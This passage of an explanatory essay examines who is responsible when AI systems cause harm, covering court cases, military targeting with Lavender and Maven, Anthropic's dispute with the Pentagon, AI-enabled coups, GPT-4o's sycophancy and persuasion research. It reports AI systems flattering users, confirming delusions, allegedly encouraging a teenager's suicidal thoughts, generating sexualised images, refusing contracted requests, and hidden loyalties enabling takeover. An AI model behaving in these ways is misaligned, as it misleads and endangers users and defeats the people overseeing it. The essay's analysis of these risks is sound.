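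In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

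The case is famous because the argument was so bad, but it carries little legal weight because other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. It also involved a simple system on the company's own website. If a more capable agent signed a bad contract after hours of unsupervised work, the company might have a more plausible excuse, because its staff might not have been able to predict what the agent would do.

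California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing in court that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. A company can still argue that its system didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. That last defence allows a company to blame the user, which is the argument behind the pen comparison.

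In one earlier case, no one took the blame for what Grok had posted. After it posted a sexualised picture of two young girls, a user prompted it to write an apology, and several news organisations reported that Grok had apologised. Another user then prompted it to post a defiant refusal to apologise. Meanwhile, xAI's press office was sending journalists an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

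### Whether a shopping agent is its user

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering customers' Amazon accounts in breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But Perplexity said in a statement that Amazon objected to AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

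Amazon and Perplexity disputed who was acting. When a user asks for a product, Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to the company's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in a customer's address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Amazon replied that a passive feature doesn't receive instructions from its maker while it works. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," in a remark quoted by Stockopedia. He suggested one in which the user hands Perplexity the key and Perplexity walks in.

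A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop. The order never took effect during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it. The court held that under the hacking law it was the users who had accessed Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. It called the assistant, "however advanced", "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The ruling rested partly on the fact that Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

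The ruling is much narrower than the word "tool" suggests. The court was interpreting a 1986 statute that punishes "whoever" gains access, a word that doesn't cover software. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. It said it was not creating new rules for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as through a claim for damages. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but thought Perplexity might still lose on other grounds.

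Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asked what the ruling means for users. If they are the ones entering Amazon's website, Amazon might sue them, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service. Goldman also mentioned the *Cablevision* case, in which a cable company ran video recorders on its own premises and a court held that the customers who pressed the button had made the copies. This complicates the argument against X, because running the machine doesn't always make a company the one who acts. But *Cablevision* and the Perplexity ruling were about who performed an act, which is a separate question from whether the company should have prevented a foreseeable abuse.

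Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the amended case but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Perplexity has therefore won the argument about access on the facts the appeals court had before it, but the case continues.

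The answer may depend on where the software runs. If an assistant works through the browser on a customer's laptop, the customer is the one shopping, but Judge Tung's comparison to a borrowed key looks more accurate if the assistant runs on the company's servers and contacts the shop from there. The customer would probably notice no difference, because the request and the batteries delivered would be the same.

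### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, bases liability mostly on whether a product was defective rather than on who acted. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for injury caused by a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use.

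Neither description gives a manufacturer much of a defence under these rules. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, even if the system acted autonomously. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party contributes to the harm, so a person injured by a defective AI system and a malicious stranger together can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

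The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Moffatt couldn't have used it to recover his fare, and a woman humiliated by a Grok image could use it only if the experience had made her ill. She would also have to persuade a court that weak refusals are a defect when someone else deliberately misuses the product. No court has yet decided that question under the new rules. Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm fit the directive more easily, because the injury is physical and the injured person is the user.

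### Who has a reason to prevent the harm

An example with invented figures shows how each description affects a company's incentives. Suppose an image service produces a million harmful pictures a year, each doing $100 of damage. A filter would stop 90 per cent of them and cost the company $15 million in equipment and lost sales. If the company has to pay for the damage, the filter saves it $90 million, so it will install one.

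The filter saves the company nothing if the system is a "tool" and only the users pay, or if it is "autonomous" and nobody pays. Either way, the company has no financial reason to act apart from its reputation. The "tool" description does give users some reason to behave, because they might have to pay, but that reason is weak when most of them are anonymous. If the victims can identify one user in a thousand, they recover $100,000 of their $100 million.

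A company can also tell customers that its agent will handle everything, then tell a court that the customer was in charge throughout. AB 316 addresses half of this problem and the European rules address more of it, though it will take a few years of cases to find out how much.

### The case for holding users responsible

The user knows relevant facts that the company doesn't, such as whether the person in the picture has consented. A swimwear shop that wants its own model in a different bikini sends much the same request as a man who wants his neighbour in one. A user who lies about consent deceives the company as well as wronging the person in the picture. It seems unfair to punish the company for a lie it took reasonable steps to detect, and the European ban allows for this by requiring adequate safeguards rather than perfect ones.

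Making companies pay for all misuse would also encourage them to block too much. If the filter in the example wrongly blocks ten million lawful requests a year, each worth $10 to the user, the public loses $100 million to prevent $90 million of damage. The company would still install the filter, because it has to pay for the damage but bears only a small part of its customers' loss. Musk's accusation that the British government was looking for an excuse for censorship was a feeble defence of undressing strangers, but a company afraid of large fines might block political satire or pictures of a cancer patient's surgery.

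Preventing misuse also reduces users' privacy. The EU regulation's suggested safeguards include detecting abuse and, for companies that run their own platforms, following up and reporting misuse. A person or software has to read what users type to do this. Many users would accept that in an image generator on a public network but object to it in an assistant that also handles their medical letters. Companies can't monitor the use of open-weight models after release, so strict liability might make them stop publishing these models.

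Holding users responsible for what they do with a tool can also protect them from large companies. If Perplexity were legally responsible for every click its assistant makes, Amazon could shut out a rival's product by suing one firm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says it told the court that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. It was defending people's freedom to choose their own software, not excusing abuse.

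How convincing this is depends mainly on how much harm a wrong refusal does. Refusing to undress photographs of real people does little harm, because few people have a lawful need to do that to someone who hasn't agreed. Wrongly refusing to help with security testing or medical research does much more, so the case for concentrating on users is much stronger there.

Responsibility also depends on how much the user decided. Grok's users asked for the harmful images, so they deserve blame whatever the company did. A Comet user who asks for batteries has chosen the purchase but not the clicks, and may not know how the assistant logs in or what Amazon's terms allow. Yet the Ninth Circuit attributed the access to Comet's users, while European regulators have concentrated on Grok's owner. Each result makes sense under the law that produced it, but anyone who assigns responsibility by calling the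 system a "tool" will get one of the two cases wrong. The more steps an agent chooses by itself, the less fair it is to hold its user responsible for them.

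## Human approval of military targets

Armed forces that use AI to pick targets promise that a person will make the final decision to strike, so that someone is responsible before any harm is done. This protects people only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how people use a machine's advice, mostly in tasks much less serious than an air strike.

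### What a person adds to a machine's advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The table gives the gap between the combination and that better performer in standard deviations, with negative numbers where the combination did worse.

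| Experiments | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Approving a target is a decision, the kind of task where people tended to make the result worse.

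One experiment helps explain the last two rows. An AI system identified fake hotel reviews correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people and 69 per cent for the two together. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Similarly, human partners helped chess programs until the programs became much better than they were.

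The comparison is a little harsh because it picks the better performer after the results are in, which an army choosing between analysts and software can't do. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy might still stop a strike on a hospital. The experiments are therefore a poor argument for removing the person, but they do show that adding a person to a more accurate system isn't automatically a safeguard.

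Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but armies usually describe approval as a person reviewing a decision that the machine has already proposed.

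### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is easiest to measure by deliberately giving people bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers.

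Two trials gave doctors ChatGPT's advice on written cases. In the first, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI could consult GPT-4o, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse, according to NEJM Clinician. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes the second trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three of them was seriously wrong. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The result is encouraging, but the doctors weren't choosing among hundreds of cases a day.

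*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers who were paid to finish quickly and had little reason to be careful. Military analysts are experts with every reason to be careful, but the radiologists were experts too, and effort matters even to people who care. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

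### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), about a system of the same name that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes, as possible targets for bombing, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

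Officers had sweeping permission to adopt the list without checking why the machine had chosen each target or examining the raw intelligence. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". That source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

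The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on whether officers had to check the targets themselves, and outsiders can't determine which is right without the army's records.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The list would have included about 3,700 people marked by mistake, and checking that they were men would have caught very few of them. A proper check was feasible. At an hour per person, 100 analysts would have needed about nine weeks. The army was in a hurry, but people still chose to do so little checking.

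As the officers described it, Lavender also closely matched Karnofsky's idea of a tool, because it scored people and displayed a list for somebody else to act on.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented American case is the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons. The system included Anthropic's Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Arms Control Association's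 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a program that wasn't connected to the military's main target database. People reviewed the site several times afterwards without updating that database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

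AI's role is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released their report by October, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. They thought AI might well have spotted the school.

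These accounts are compatible, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years before. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* quotes no official who says it did. On present evidence, the strike seems to have resulted from a mistaken instruction, with the software and the missile working as people had set them up to, but using information that was years out of date.

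### How volume turns approval into a formality

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many people can work at once and can review fixed targets long in advance. But using software to produce more targets does not by itself increase the number of reviewers.

The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of targets, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of targets are wrong. If reviewers have two hours for each of 1,000 targets and catch 80 per cent of the errors, they approve ten wrong targets. If the same reviewers then have to check 10,000 targets in the same total time, with 12 minutes for each, and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, they approve 400.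 Ten times as many targets have produced forty times as many mistakes, even though the AI is as accurate as before and a person still approves every strike.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). But the example doesn't depend on that, because even a sceptical reviewer can't compare old and new satellite images in 20 seconds. Rejecting a target also takes more work than approving one, since the reviewer has to explain the rejection to a commander who is waiting for targets. Users of coding agents often switch off approval altogether, even though they face far less pressure.

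Minab suggests that time alone isn't enough. The military had years to find the school, but reviewers using the same old database as everyone else had little reason to doubt the database. A second opinion based on the same information will usually repeat the first. If a system also writes the legal case for each strike, the reviewer reads only a fluent argument for approval.

Several conditions should therefore make review more effective:

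- The reviewer has information that did not go into the recommendation, such as a new photograph or a search of public maps.
- The reviewer is better than the machine at the particular thing being checked.
- The number of targets depends on how many people can review properly.
- The reviewer makes a judgement before seeing the machine's, which reduces over-reliance in experiments, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes.
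- A reviewer can reject a target without having to justify the delay.

The military sometimes meets some of these conditions. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, so trained analysts can probably improve on its results. But US doctrine makes a separate check of the intelligence behind a target optional, and nobody has said publicly whether one was done for Minab.

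AI could also do some of the reviewing. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compared every target with public maps might have found the school, and fatigue wouldn't affect its checks. It would work like the traffic light in the medical trial, on a larger scale, and would work best if it drew people's attention to the doubtful targets. If commanders treat a green light as permission to skip the human check, the automation bias will shift to the checking program.

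There is little evidence from real wars that AI makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the US introduced it, though other things may have caused the rise.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes is enforcing someone's policy. Abraham's sources said the Israeli army had a permissive policy on civilian casualties, and an officer who spent an hour checking each name on Lavender's list would still have applied it.

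In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who should set such policies. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their products. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that mass surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. In February Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

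Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. One law defines such a risk mainly as an adversary that might sabotage a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under that law was unlawful. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for the company's "arrogance" in criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

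The other law is broader and covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

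The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other parts of the government can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

### Who should set the limits

The case for leaving the decision to government is that voters can remove a government, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. A company that can decide which military operations its software will support has some influence over foreign policy. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with other convictions refused to let its software help defend a particular ally. Commanders also have good reason not to depend on a system if they can't predict whether it will do a lawful task. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved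 threat assessments and classified documents.

The first argument for letting a supplier set limits is that it is free not to sell something. Anthropic stated its terms openly, and the Pentagon could buy from a rival. Allowing any "lawful" use is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Surveillance law developed when watching millions of people took an enormous staff, but an AI system could read everything a government may legally collect. The officials who want to use a system are often the first to decide what the law allows, and courts may take years to correct them.

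The two refusals should be judged separately. Anthropic is well placed to judge whether Claude is reliable enough to fire weapons, because that is largely an engineering question. How much the state may watch its citizens is a political question, and legislators have the best claim to settle it, ahead of both the Pentagon and Anthropic. Until they do, a supplier's refusal is a weak but useful substitute, as long as the government can buy from other suppliers. If one company's model were far better than the rest, its refusal would amount to a veto.

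Anthropic's limit on weapons still allowed Claude to help rank over 1,000 targets in a day, because people approved the strikes. If that approval takes 20 seconds, a permitted system differs little in practice from a fully autonomous one.

### Seizing power without many helpers

Soldiers, clerks and engineers have always been another limit on leaders, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. Today even a dictator needs an army and a civil service. If AI systems could do their work, a few people might take control of a country, including an established democracy.

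They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that they appear to serve an army or government but really serve one person. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use the AI's superior planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking against everyone else.

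The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and expose it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is about 13 per cent. If AI replaces 90 of them, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do. A plot can therefore collapse all at once, or succeed because everyone expects it to.

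One reply is that no existing AI could do this. Davidson and his co-authors mainly worry about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and armies still consist of people. If institutions adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments would also have time to prepare. Maven is a reason not to rely on slow adoption, because it was already central to a major war, although it still needed thousands of people to gather intelligence and carry out the strikes.

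Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. The systems could take power from them, and the plotters would have already replaced the people who might have prevented it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would expose the country to both the plot itself and a takeover by the AI systems.

A more hopeful reply is that other people will have AI too, and a parliament, a court or a rival ministry with equally good systems could detect a plot and resist it. This works only if access is widely shared, so Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best systems with several parties. They also want companies to audit those systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company to plant a hidden loyalty and would reduce the veto that worried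 the Pentagon. But if a government buys only from suppliers that accept its terms in full, having several adds little protection against the government itself.

AI systems could also refuse to help with a coup, as the troops in Moscow did. In principle this is consistent with "all lawful uses", because a coup is illegal, but the people attempting one usually claim emergency powers and say that their orders are lawful. A system that accepts this claim will help, so refusing requires a judgment of the law from someone other than the person giving the order. That judgment might come from a court, but at present it mostly comes from the company that trained the system. Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of such companies among the people who might attempt a coup.

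## Chatbots that change what their users want

In the cases so far, people had a goal before the AI started work. Toyama's theory requires this, because it treats technology as a multiplier of intentions people already have. But people also ask chatbots whether to leave a husband, how to vote and what to believe about an illness, and the conversation can change what they want. This can happen even with tool AI, such as a chatbot that only answers questions and never acts.

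### The update that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

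During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total and quality for the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third, so training can favor flattery without anyone intending it.

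OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the people who tried the update in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the trial. User approval therefore misled OpenAI twice, first during training and then during the trial.

The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when its metrics look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026).

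This failure doesn't fit neatly into any of the three routes to harm. OpenAI didn't want a flattering chatbot, but many users would have said the flattering answer was what they were asking for if they had seen it beforehand.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that it systematically isolated him from the people he loved. They say OpenAI designed a defective product and failed to warn parents about known dangers.

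OpenAI called the death devastating but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also blames his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI says the complaint quotes the conversations selectively, but outsiders can't check this because the logs it submitted in reply are under seal.

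The appeal to the terms of service is the weakest part of this defence. A contract clause does little to protect a teenager in crisis, and OpenAI had written in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". Liability rules differ on how far a company is responsible for a use it forbids but can foresee.

The argument about causes is more serious, because a suicide rarely has a single cause. But even if Adam's suicidal thoughts came first, ChatGPT could have strengthened them or made him less likely to get help. His parents claim, in part, that the conversations changed what he wanted to do and whom he was willing to tell. If they are right, "misuse" is the wrong word, because it implies that the user arrived with a settled purpose.

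In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over Matthew Raine's objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). The lawyers who asked for the grouping blame ChatGPT's design, including its memory for intimate details, human-like manner and constant availability. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a joint leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists the Raines' lawsuit among a growing number against the company.

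### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots distort people's beliefs or choices. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of such distortion in 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer app. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models read and sorted the conversations.

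The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about nature, which distorts her values. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks, which distorts her action.

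Conversations rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user who expressed regret or acted on a false belief.

| What could be distorted | Severe potential means | Share of conversations | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
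| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 0.01 to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01 to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so it isn't a fraction of the column before it.

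A rate of 0.076 per cent is about one conversation in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative assumption, that is 76,000 a day, or nearly 28 million a year. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

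Claude much more often agreed with something the user already suspected than invented a false belief. The user built on that agreement, and the suspicion grew. Some users came to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In other conversations, users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The first pattern resembles amplification because the suspicion came from the user, but a person who starts with a passing worry and ends by cutting off his family has acquired an intention during the conversation.

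Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also received a higher share, presumably because the users didn't know it was false. Ratings were much lower where people had acted against their own values, since many of them had noticed doing so.

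A company that trained on these ratings would therefore reward some of the behaviour it should prevent, as OpenAI did. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite bad answers. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, so that part of Anthropic's training didn't seem to encourage the problem, but it didn't correct it either.

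These rates are rough. If the sorting mislabelled only one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of belief, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and missed anyone who later regretted Claude's advice without telling it. The results may not apply to other chatbots. Problems became more common in the conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different people were leaving ratings.

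### Persuasion on purpose

Those conversations mostly went wrong without anyone trying to change the user's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on deliberate persuasion, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

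AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. Ordinary members of the public raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them and could win £1,000. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

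The advantage came mostly from volume. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier research that also found that facts matter more than tailoring a message to the person, though one study it cites found a clear benefit from tailoring.

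Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell when their conversation partner was making things up.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised 6.6p more per person and AI raised 21.3p more. The same persuasive skill would also help a fraudster.

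Most of AI's effect on opinions faded, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants recontacted after five to ten months. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. But a chatbot that someone uses every day could repeatedly renew a fading effect.

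Such a system is an ordinary amplifier for the campaign or charity that writes its instructions. The person it talks to didn't choose its goal and may not know what it is. The claim that AI magnifies human intent is therefore true here, but it doesn't specify whether that intent is the user's.

### When giving people what they want reduces their control

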